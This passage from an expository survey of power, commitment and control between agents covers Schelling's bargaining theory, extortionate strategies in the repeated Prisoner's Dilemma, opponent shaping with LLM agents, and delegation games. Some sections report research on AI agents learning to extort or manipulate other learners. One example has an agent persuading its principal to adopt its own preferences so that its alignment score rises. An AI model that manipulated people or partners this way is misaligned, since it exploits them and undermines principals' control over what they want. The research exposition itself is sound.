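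In the handover game, B has the same trouble with a promise to pick *b*. If B can bind itself to keep the promise, A hands over. B's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and A's from 1 to 2, although B has only given up an option.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) centres his account of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, which the seller knows. The seller would accept much less, so both would prefer many possible prices to no sale, and either could give way. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

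The seller could have committed first, at $19,000. If they negotiate by post and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives, there is no sale. Schelling points out that being known to be out of reach can be an advantage, because no message can stop that person from committing.

Schelling also distinguishes threats from promises. A threat, in his sense, is a commitment to do something one would have no reason to do when the time came, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way. A threat that works doesn't lower the payoff of whoever made it, because it never has to be carried out, but a promise that works still has to be kept. B's promise in the handover game lowers its payoff by 1, since B ends up with *b* when it could otherwise have taken *c*. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but few people would lend money to one they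 couldn't sue.

### The leader's advantage

Game theorists study commitment with *Stackelberg games*, in which a *leader* commits to a strategy and a *follower* sees the commitment and picks its best reply. A moves first in the handover game, but B becomes the leader if it can commit to a strategy before A moves.

B can then do better than promising *b* by committing to a lottery that picks *b* with probability *p* and *c* otherwise. Handing over is worth 2*p* to A, so A hands over if *p* is above 1/2. B gets *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*, which increases as *p* decreases.

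| B's commitment | A's best reply | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fix *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Always *b* | Hand over | 2 | 1 |
| *b* three times in four | Hand over | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| *b* slightly more than half the time | Hand over | Just over 1 | Just under 1.5 |

So the ability to commit can help both agents, but a leader that uses it fully leaves the follower with almost none of the gain.

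A player who has to move first can do better by committing to a lottery than to a fixed move. In matching pennies, if B has to put down its penny first, where A can see it, A matches it and B always loses. But if B can commit to tossing its penny, and A learns only that B will toss, B wins half the time. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that leading is never a disadvantage in two-player games where the leader may commit to a random strategy. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those from the Nash equilibria of the original game, where both players move at once.

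Sometimes leading only determines which equilibrium the players reach. In *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver who commits to going straight selects the equilibrium they prefer. More generally, according to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the leader's best commitment involves no randomizing, that commitment and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium, except in games with certain ties.

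### What makes a commitment credible

An agent's commitment is credible if the other agent can see that, when the time comes, carrying it out will be the first agent's only option or its best one. This can be achieved by removing the alternatives or by attaching a large enough penalty to them. For example, a penalty of more than 1 for picking *c* makes *c* worth less to B than *b*.

The penalty only helps if whoever holds the right to it can't be persuaded to give it up. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third person refuses, the seller can sell at $16,000, and the third person collects nothing. Similarly, if an outsider holds the right to B's penalty, B could offer them part of the 1 it would gain by switching to *c* after A has handed over. The outsider would otherwise get nothing, because B would keep its promise.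 A is a safer holder of that right, since A loses 2 if B picks *c*. So the penalty for breaking a promise needs to be owed to the person who relies on the promise, whereas the penalty for not carrying out a threat needs to be owed to somebody the threatened person can't reach.

The other agent also has to learn of the commitment before acting, and the terms have to leave little room for judgement. Once a threat has failed, both sides would rather not see it carried out, so both will look for a loophole. If the threatened agent can see the loophole in advance, the threat is weaker.

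Where no contract is available, Schelling suggests dividing a promise or threat into small steps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they pay in many small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep paying so that the other does too. Threats can be divided in the same way. A foreign aid donor may not be believed when threatening to end aid altogether, but can cut it slightly after each small misuse.

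### Why counting options misses this

Here are the measures from earlier sections, applied before and after B binds itself to *b*.

| | B is free | B is bound to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Goals A can force | 4 | 5 |
| Goals B can force | 2 | 1 |
| POWER of B, three equally likely goals | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Empowerment of B | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Payoff to B | 0 | 1 |

B has lost control if we measure control by the number of goals it can force. Its POWER, the average best reward over possible goals, has not changed, because B could get only *a* before and can get only *b* now.

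POWER takes the other agents' strategies as given, so it misses the influence an agent gains by making a commitment that changes those strategies. Turner acknowledged this gap, using the game of Chicken as his example. If one driver is convinced that the other will tear off his steering wheel, she swerves, and he benefits. Turner described the commitment as coming first in "logical time", meaning that one agent's decision is settled before the other starts to reason about it, regardless of which agent acts first in real time. He regarded the problem as outside the scope of his work with Stavrianos, which was about competition for resources.

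Giving B an extra move in the game form that lets it bind itself doesn't increase the number of goals B can force. B could already force {*a*, *b*} by planning to pick *b*. The list of goals B can force describes what would happen if B stuck to its plan, but not whether A believes B will.

Dahl's *M* does register the difference if we treat binding as B's act. A is certain to hand over if B binds itself and never hands over if B doesn't, so *M* is 1. But B uses up all its control in getting the outcome it wants. Once B has bound itself, A alone chooses between *a* and *b*. We therefore have to say at what time we are measuring control.

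### Fixing another player's score

When agents meet repeatedly, one can reward or punish the other in every round. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that this gives far more control in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma than people had assumed.

They use these payoffs for players X and Y:

| Outcome of a round | Payoff to X | Payoff to Y | Chance that X cooperates next |
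|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | *p*₁ |
| 2. Only X cooperates | 0 | 5 | *p*₂ |
| 3. Only Y cooperates | 5 | 0 | *p*₃ |
| 4. Both defect | 1 | 1 | *p*₄ |

X remembers only the last round, so the four probabilities are its whole strategy. The game goes on indefinitely, and a player's score is its average payoff per round. Press and Dyson derive their result from a determinant that X can set to zero, so they call these *zero-determinant strategies*. A shorter argument leads to the same place:

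1. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over the long run. X cooperates in outcomes 1 and 2, so it cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all rounds.
2. Each outcome also determines how likely X is to cooperate in the next round. The share of rounds in which X cooperates is therefore also *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives (*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0. This is true whatever Y does.
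4. The scores are averages with the same shares. X's is *s*_X = 3*v*₁ + 5*v*₃ + *v*₄, and Y's is *s*_Y = 3*v*₁ + 5*v*₂ + *v*₄.
5. Suppose X picks its probabilities so that, for every outcome, the number multiplying *v* in step 3 equals α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus γ. Step 3 then becomes α*s*_X + β*s*_Y + γ = 0.

X can therefore force a linear relation between the two scores by itself. It can't force every such relation, because the four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

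If α is 0, the relation contains only Y's score, so X has fixed that score. For example, suppose X cooperates with probability 0.8 after both cooperated, 0.4 after only one did, and 0.2 after neither did. The numbers in step 3 are then −0.2, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each of which equals 0.4 minus a fifth of Y's payoff. So 0.4 − 0.2*s*_Y = 0, and Y averages 2 per round however it plays. X can fix Y's score at any value from 1 to 3 this way.

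X can't fix its own payoff. With the strategy above, X gets about 3.67 if Y always cooperates and 0.75 if Y always defects. Y therefore partly controls X's payoff, and because X completely controls Y's, Y loses nothing by hurting X.

Press and Dyson prove that, against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that remembers one round, so remembering more doesn't help Y.

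### An extortionate strategy

X can also make Y's interests serve its own. Both players get 1 if they always defect. Suppose X wants its gain above 1 to be three times Y's gain, or

*s*_X − 1 = 3(*s*_Y − 1).

For each outcome, we subtract 1 from each player's payoff, then subtract three times Y's result from X's. This gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. Dividing by 26 makes these numbers small enough to yield probabilities: X cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only X did, 7/26 after only Y did, and never after both defected. Here is what the two players get.

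| What Y does | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tosses a coin in each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Copies X's last move (*tit-for-tat*) | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

If Y always cooperates, X still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, so X gets more than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation, and Y gets less. But always cooperating is still the best Y can do against X's strategy, so if Y keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score, it will drift towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5, and Y reached full cooperation in every run, though they didn't prove that it always does.

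As the factor grows, X's best score approaches 13/3, but Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y with almost no reason to cooperate.

### Refusing, retaliating and being generous

Y doesn't have to accept. If it switches from always cooperating to always defecting, it loses 0.91 per round and X loses 2.73. A Y that realises X might change its strategy can refuse in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is pointless, however, if X has fixed its strategy and is no longer there to change it, which is Schelling's point about being out of reach. To extort Y effectively, X needs both the right probabilities and Y's belief that X won't reconsider.

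Experiments with people are consistent with this. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports on games between people and computer programs that played extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may have seen less point in punishing a computer, although other explanations are possible.

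Extortioners also do badly against each other. If X and Y each demand three times the other's gain, both demands are met only when each scores 1. This matters in a population where strategies that earn more become more common.

Unlike the extortioner, a *generous* strategy accepts a loss three times its partner's, relative to mutual cooperation: *s*_X − 3 = 3(*s*_Y − 3). A player can enforce this relation by cooperating with probability 1 after both players cooperated, 2/11 after only it cooperated, 1 after only its partner cooperated, and 4/11 after both defected.

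| Score of | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner | 1 | 2.5 |
| A generous player | 1.5 | 3 |

When the two meet, the extortioner scores 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. But the generous player has the higher score in each column, so generous players earn more on average whatever the mix of these two strategies, and they spread. A strategy can therefore die out even if it wins every match in which the scores differ.

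Simulated evolution with many more strategies also tends to favour generous ones, but a lone generous player does badly among players who always defect. It gets about 0.69, while the defectors get 1 from one another. A lone extortioner there also gets 1, the same as the defectors. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution, but can do well if players recognise their own kind and treat them differently. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all of them.

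### Steering how another agent learns

A player X who can fix Y's score can also vary it. Press and Dyson suggest that X could raise Y's score whenever Y's last thousand moves had some arbitrary property, and so train Y to show that property. X would then control what Y learns.

*Opponent shaping* is the attempt to build agents that discover how to do this by themselves. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such algorithm, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learning agent adjusts its strategy θ¹ to increase its expected reward *V*¹(θ¹, θ²), taking the other agent's strategy θ² as it is. A LOLA agent instead increases

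*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²),

where Δθ² is the change the other agent will make in its next learning step. This change depends on θ¹, since the other agent learns from how the first one plays. The LOLA agent therefore picks θ¹ partly for the lesson it teaches. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners usually end up defecting, whereas LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts.

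LOLA looks only one step ahead, has to know or estimate how the other agent learns, and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. That last assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Later methods let the shaper find out by trial and error how its play changes the other agent over many learning steps. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. They trained pairs of copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model that Google released in 2024, to play games by producing one symbol per move. Training worked as follows:

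1. The two agents play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The ordinary learner updates itself to earn more per episode. The shaper doesn't update yet.
3. They play five such episodes, which make up one trial. The shaper's prompt contains the last move and a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred in the trial.
4. The shaper updates itself to increase its total reward over the whole trial. It can therefore learn to accept a loss in one episode if this changes the other agent in a way that pays off later.

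The table shows average rewards per round after training. Each game has its own payoffs. In *Stag Hunt*, hunting a stag gives the highest reward but works only if both players do it, while hunting a hare is safe.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
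| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The results were similar whether the other agent's initial level of cooperation was higher or lower. An ordinary learner that received the extra information about past moves did not achieve the same effect, so the information alone doesn't explain it. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led both agents to the better equilibrium, which nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners failed to reach.

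These results reflect the ordinary learner's poor defense as much as the shaper's skill. In matching pennies, a player who tosses its penny averages 0 against any opponent, yet the learner lost nearly every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could have averaged at least 1 by always defecting. An extortioner of Press and Dyson's kind has to leave its victim slightly better off than mutual defection would, but this shaper did not. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that they used only one small model and games with two moves each, and that agents able to talk might shape each other quite differently.

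Another method, *Advantage Alignment*, implements shaping as a simple correction to ordinary training. The agent gets extra credit for helping the other agent when its own recent results have been better than expected, and for hurting the other when they have been worse, which in effect rewards reciprocity (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight training runs and 256 test games for each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents nearly always cooperated with one another and with an agent that always cooperates, and defected against one that always defects. In another game, they also avoided being exploited by agents that standard training had made selfish. These tests measure how the agents respond to different partners, so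 they provide evidence that the agents are hard to exploit, but not that they can change what a partner learns.

Shaping can also arise without a special algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from what came before, to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies of the kind Press and Dyson studied. The agents did not know whom they were facing, so to do well they had to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

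Weis and colleagues then studied each step of the process separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply within a single game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent can be led into cooperating on unfair terms. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative.

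Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would have been stuck at 1 each because their strategies are fixed, whereas each of these agents also adapts to the other's pressure. In the full experiment, the agents ended up cooperating across ten training runs. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues gave them their opponent's identity or trained them only against each other, because they then didn't need to learn to adapt within a game. Weis and colleagues expect language models, which also adapt to the text in their context, to show the same dynamics, but their agents were small models trained only on this one game.

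## Control over an agent that acts on one's behalf

People often reach their goals through others who have agreed to act for them, such as lawyers or plumbers, or through software. This is more common than extortion, in which one agent gets what it wants from another by making every alternative worse. Helpers let people do more than they could alone, but the result then depends on each helper's goals and ability, and on how well several helpers work together.

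### Depending on another agent

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues made dependence the basis of a theory of social interaction. Agent *i* depends on agent *j* for a goal if *i* wants the goal and cannot achieve it alone, but *j* can.

Suppose Ann has a well and her neighbour Bob has a generator. Each can supply the other, which lowers the supplier's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. The payoffs below list Ann's first and Bob's second.

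| | Bob supplies power | Bob supplies nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann supplies water | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann supplies nothing | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann threatens to cut off the water unless Bob pays her, Bob can make the same threat about the electricity. Now suppose Ann buys a generator. Bob still needs her water, but she no longer needs his electricity, so she can charge him almost 3 for water that costs her 1. Ann now meets Bowles's condition for power over Bob, which neither met while they depended on each other.

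*Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence* (Turrini, 2011) presents work with Davide Grossi that defines dependence in game-theoretic terms. A best reply is normally the strategy that is best for the agent who plays it. Turrini also considers which of *j*'s strategies is best for *i*, given what everyone else does. If *j* plays such a strategy, *i* depends on *j* for that strategy.

We can draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it depends on. When Ann and Bob both supply, each has an arrow to the other, which makes a cycle. When neither supplies, each plays the best reply for itself, so each has an arrow to itself, as every agent does in a Nash equilibrium. When only Ann supplies, Bob has arrows to Ann and to himself, and Ann has none. Turrini describes the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an imbalance. Cycles can be longer, as when Ann helps Bob, Bob helps Cem and Cem helps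 Ann.

The arrows leave out how much is at stake, so they don't measure power. If the water were worth 30 to Bob, the arrows would be the same, but Ann could ask for far more. The basic definition also counts ties. Once Ann has her own generator, Bob's no longer affects her, so whatever he does with it is "best" for her, and she still counts as depending on him. Turrini mentions the option of requiring a strictly best reply, which would remove this arrow.

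What an agent can observe also affects which other agents it depends on. Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno's *A typology of relationships and goals for coordination and regulation* distinguishes the part of the environment an agent can change from the part it can see. A program that can save files to a remote store but cannot read them back has to rely on another agent to find out whether the files arrived.

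### Exchanging favours

Turrini calls a combination of strategies *reciprocal* if we can divide the agents into groups, each linked by a cycle. An agent with an arrow to itself can be a group of one. He proves that a combination is reciprocal exactly when some exchange of strategies among the agents would turn it into a Nash equilibrium. In the exchange, each agent chooses the strategy of the agent it depends on in the cycle. That strategy is already the best one by the chooser's own payoffs, so no chooser wants to change it. If Ann controlled Bob's generator and Bob controlled Ann's well, both would turn on the supply.

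Sometimes agents can literally make this exchange. In a story that Turrini takes from Rohit Parikh, a passer-by offers $100 to whichever of two horsemen owns the slower horse, and neither moves. A second passer-by suggests that they swap horses, and each then rides as fast as he can. The swap transfers control, like handing over variables in van der Hoek and colleagues' logic.

In other cases the agents can only promise to act for each other. *Forbidding undesirable agreements* (Turrini, Grossi and colleagues, 2013) uses the plot of *Strangers on a Train*, in which two men consider murdering for each other so that neither has a motive for the murder he commits. Each gets 2 if both do nothing and 8 if both carry out the plan. If only one kills, he gets 1 and the other gets 9. Neither man can hand over control of his actions, so they would need one of Schelling's ways to make a promise binding.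 The example also shows that reciprocity can badly harm people outside the cycle.

Turrini uses these exchanges to restrict what coalitions can do. On the usual account, A and B together can force any outcome of the handover game, including *c*, even though A would never join a coalition to force *c*. In Turrini's *dependence games*, a coalition can act only through an exchange in which each member's strategy is best for some member, whatever the other agents do. A's handing over is best for B whatever B picks, and B's picking *b* is best for A whatever A does. So the only single outcome A and B can bring about together is *b*.

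This restriction seems right for agreements but too strict for agents who act alone. Fixing *a* isn't A's best strategy if B would pick *b*, so A cannot force *a* in a dependence game, even though the rules allow it.

### Delegation games

A person who appoints a delegate wants it to pursue the person's goals as though they were its own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games with several *principals*, each of whom has one *agent*. Only the agents act, and each combination of their strategies gives a payoff to every agent and a separate payoff to every principal.

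In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The cars' payoffs reflect speed and comfort, but the passengers have their own preferences.

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

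Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 5 in total, when they could have had 10.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish a failure of *control*, where an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, from a failure of *cooperation*, where the agents don't work well together. Either can be a problem of *alignment* (what the agents want) or *capability* (how well they pursue it). These two distinctions give four measures, each with a best possible value of 1.

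| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the agent want what its principal wants? (IA) | How close does the agent come to its best reply? (IC) |
| Cooperation | Do the agents want the same things as one another? (CA) | How much of the possible joint gain do the agents achieve? (CC) |

To compare preferences, we first have to put payoffs on a common scale, because doubling all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change what it prefers. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value *c*, such as the average, from each payoff. They then divide by *m*, which measures the overall size of the resulting list of numbers. Let *v*_*i* be agent *i*'s payoffs after this step and *v̂*_*i* its principal's. Then

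IA_*i* = 1 − ½ · *m*(*v̂*_*i* − *v*_*i*).

This is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues take the midpoint of the payoffs as *c* and the largest absolute value as *m*. Car 1 scores 1/3 and car 2 scores 5/6. They chose this *m* to keep the arithmetic simple, but an agent can then score 0 without having fully opposite preferences. In their experiments, they avoid this problem by using the average for *c* and the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the list for *m*.

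Individual capability compares what an agent gets with the worst and best it could have got, given what the others do:

IC_*i* = (actual payoff − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

For collective alignment, we compare each agent with an imaginary one that wants only to increase the total payoff. If *μ* is that agent's payoffs on the common scale,

CA = 1 − Σ_*i* *w*_*i* · *m*(*μ* − *v*_*i*),

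where the weight *w*_*i* is agent *i*'s share of the total size of everyone's payoffs. The two cars have a CA of 1/3.

Collective capability is the largest number CC for which the agents reach an average payoff of at least

*W*_error + CC · (*W*_best − *W*_Nash).

*W*_best is the highest possible average, and *W*_Nash is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium. *W*_error is the worst average that could result if each agent made mistakes as large as its IC allows. For perfect individual agents, *W*_error equals *W*_Nash. The best average for the cars is 4 and their equilibrium gives 3, so with a CC of 0.5 they would average at least 3.5. With a CC of 1 they would take different routes. The cars' total is the same whichever takes the motorway, but their passengers would get 10 in one case and 6 in the other.

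### Loyal agents and a bad result

Even if an agent has exactly the same goals as its principal and pursues them without error, the principal can still do very badly. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each has a program that runs a pump. If both programs pump sparingly, each farmer gets 95% of a full harvest. If both pump freely, the well runs dry and each farmer gets 5%. If only one pumps freely, its farmer gets a full harvest and the other gets nothing.

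Each program's payoffs are its farmer's harvest, so both programs have an IA of 1. Each program always plays its best reply, so both have an IC of 1. But they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both pump freely and each farmer gets 5. Only CC, which is 0, reflects this failure to cooperate.

Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs, even with perfect control of each agent. The farmers' loss of 90 is nine tenths of that range. In Turrini's terms, each program can do the other a favour by pumping sparingly, and the two favours form a cycle. If each program ran the other's pump, both would pump sparingly.

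Having similar goals doesn't solve the problem either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named more pays a small bonus to whoever named less. They agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum allowed. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible sums grows, CA approaches 1 while the loss approaches the whole range.

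The farmer example also shows a problem with the definition of IC. If both programs pumped sparingly, each would get 95, the worse of its two options, because the other option would have given it 100. A literal reading of the definition would then make IC 0 for both, although they had reached the best joint result. We therefore have to measure IC when an agent acts on its own and CC when the agents act together, as Sourbut and colleagues do when they estimate the measures from data.

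### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible one. With *n* principals,

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) · Σ_*i* *m̂*_*i* (1 − IA_*i*) + *r* · [(*W*_Nash − *W*_error) + (1 − CC)(*W*_best − *W*_Nash)] + *R*.

The first term covers agents that want something different from their principals. *m̂*_*i* is the size of principal *i*'s payoffs, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure size. The terms in square brackets cover individual mistakes and failures to cooperate, and *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. For the farmers, the first term is 0, there are no mistakes, *r* is 1 and *R* is 0. The limit is therefore (1 − 0)(95 − 5) = 90, which is exactly what they lose. If the programs had a CC of 0.5, the farmers could lose at most 45.

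*R* allows an agent to value an outcome more or less than its principal does. Suppose only one of two people can have an afternoon appointment, which is worth 10 to the first and 2 to the second, while their agents value it at 1 and 2. Each agent wants the appointment for its own principal, so alignment is perfect, but agents that maximise their own total payoff will give it to the second person. Perfect scores for IA, IC and CC therefore guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. They guarantee the highest total payoff for the principals if every agent's payoffs are also the same multiple of its principal's.

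A second bound limits the loss from conflict that no amount of skill can remove. The gap between the best possible average and what everyone would get if each got their favourite outcome is at most (*K*/*n*) · Σ_*i* *m*_*i* · (1 − CA), where *m*_*i* is the size of agent *i*'s payoffs. This bound can be very loose. The farmers' programs have a CA of about 0.26 with the measure of size from the experiments, and the bound is about 71, but the actual gap is 100 − 95 = 5.

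Small mistakes can also matter much more when several agents interact. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any margin of error, there is a game where perfect agents would give everyone their favourite outcome, but agents whose errors are within that margin may end up close to the worst one.

The theorem limits the damage from misalignment, but more alignment doesn't always help. In the handover game, suppose a principal with B's payoffs appoints an agent that prefers *b* to *c*, which gives the agent an IA of about 0.57. If A knows the agent's preference and the principal can't replace the agent in time, the appointment has the same effect as B committing to *b*. The principal then gets 1, whereas a perfectly aligned agent would have earned it 0. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as necessary, in general, for good outcomes. This case is an exception, though agents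 with a high CC would not have needed the commitment.

### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues checked these results on randomly generated games. In one experiment, they fixed three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes each for every value. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

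For each game in these experiments, the program listed the combinations of non-randomised strategies whose total payoff to the agents fell within the range that IC and CC allow, then averaged the principals' payoffs over them. No agent learned or chose anything, so the results show what the definitions imply in typical random games, but not whether real delegates behave this way.

In practice nobody knows the whole game, so Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples. They drew outcomes from 100 random games of various sizes, from 10 to 10,000 outcomes, and recorded every principal's and agent's payoffs. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability because it only requires comparing the payoffs in the sample. To estimate capability, we also need to know what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, which we may never observe if their abilities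 are fixed.

If no payoff is negative and we observe the agents both alone and together, we can at least find upper limits on CC and IC. With enough data, CC is at most the lowest average payoff the agents reach together divided by the highest. If the averages range from 60 to 80, for example, CC is at most 0.75. An agent's IC is at most the lowest ratio of what it gets alone to the most we have seen it get against the same strategies.

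These limits hold only if the sample eventually includes every outcome that agents of that ability could produce. The farmers' programs always pump freely, so the lowest and highest averages are both 5 and the limit on CC is 1, although the true value is 0. Someone who looked only at the record could conclude that the programs were cooperating perfectly. Even estimating alignment, which is easier, requires observing what each outcome is worth to the principal and to the agent. With real people and AI systems, these values are usually what we are trying to find out.

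### When agreement is not control

A principal in a delegation game has no moves, so it cannot force any goal that isn't certain to come about anyway. The four measures can still describe how well such a principal does and identify the cause of a bad result. The farmers could not use a list of forced goals to decide whether to replace their programs or let the programs make agreements with each other.

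But IA measures agreement, and two parties can agree by accident. Suppose a landlord keeps a building at 20 degrees because he likes it that way, and his tenant happens to like the same temperature. As her agent, the landlord has an IA of 1, but he would still keep the building at 20 if she came to prefer 23. In Barry's terms she is lucky, and IA doesn't distinguish this luck from control because the model doesn't specify how an agent's behaviour would change if its principal's preferences did. Principals in the model also can't instruct, correct or dismiss an agent, although Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending it to let principals act and to let agents serve more than one principal.

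The formula for IA also needs a definite set of payoffs for the principal. Suppose a client asks an assistant to book a hotel but hasn't decided whether she wants somewhere quiet or somewhere central. We could calculate IA for each possibility and report the range. Averaging the payoffs instead can hide the difference between a client who is undecided and one who doesn't care. If a client is equally likely to hold one set of preferences or its exact opposite, her average payoffs are all the same. The formula then gives an IA of ½ for any agent that has preferences, just as it would if she didn't care.

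The measure is least reliable when the agent can change what its principal wants. If car 1 persuades its passenger to value the routes exactly as it does, its IA rises from 1/3 to 1, although it drives the same way. By her old preferences, the passenger still gets 2, the least she could get. Chin and colleagues count setting goals as part of control, so on their account she may have lost some control even though the score rose to its maximum.

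We could judge the car by what the passenger wanted before it spoke to her. This works if the car told her that the beach road was flooded, because she still wants a pleasant journey and has only learned which road to take. It works less well when an agent changes a person's goals. A music teacher may lead a student to love pieces she once found unbearable, and few people would say that the student had lost control of what she listens to. Before we can calculate IA for such a student, we have to decide which influences on her goals are acceptable, because the formula doesn't specify them.

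## Dominance as a ranking built from many contests

Unlike a client and the assistant who books her hotel, two hens have not agreed which of them is supposed to serve the other. But when both want the same grain, the same hen usually gives way. The Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe noticed this at age ten and began recording which hen pecked which. In 1922 he published the ranking we now call a pecking order, or *dominance hierarchy*.

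Most biologists now use a definition by Drews, which Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) quote in *The centennial of the pecking order*. Dominance is a pattern in repeated contests between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A single victory, of the kind we considered when two goals conflict, is therefore not enough. An individual also can't be dominant by itself, because the pattern belongs to the pair. Biologists used to treat access to food or mates as a sign of dominance, but this caused problems because such access often turned out not to be closely related to aggression.

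### Scoring a record of contests

A *win matrix* records how often each individual beat each of the others. Suppose four agents have met in pairs, nine times per pair.

| Wins of | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 1 | – | 7 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |

*David's score* gives an agent more credit for beating opponents that win a lot themselves. De Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006), in *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies*, calculate it as follows:

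1. For each pair, estimate *i*'s chance of beating *j* as *D*_*ij* = (wins + ½)/(contests + 1). Winning one contest out of one gives 0.75 and winning ten out of ten gives 0.95, whereas the plain share of wins would be 1 in both cases. If two agents never met, both get 0.
2. Add up *i*'s chances against all its opponents. Call this *w*.
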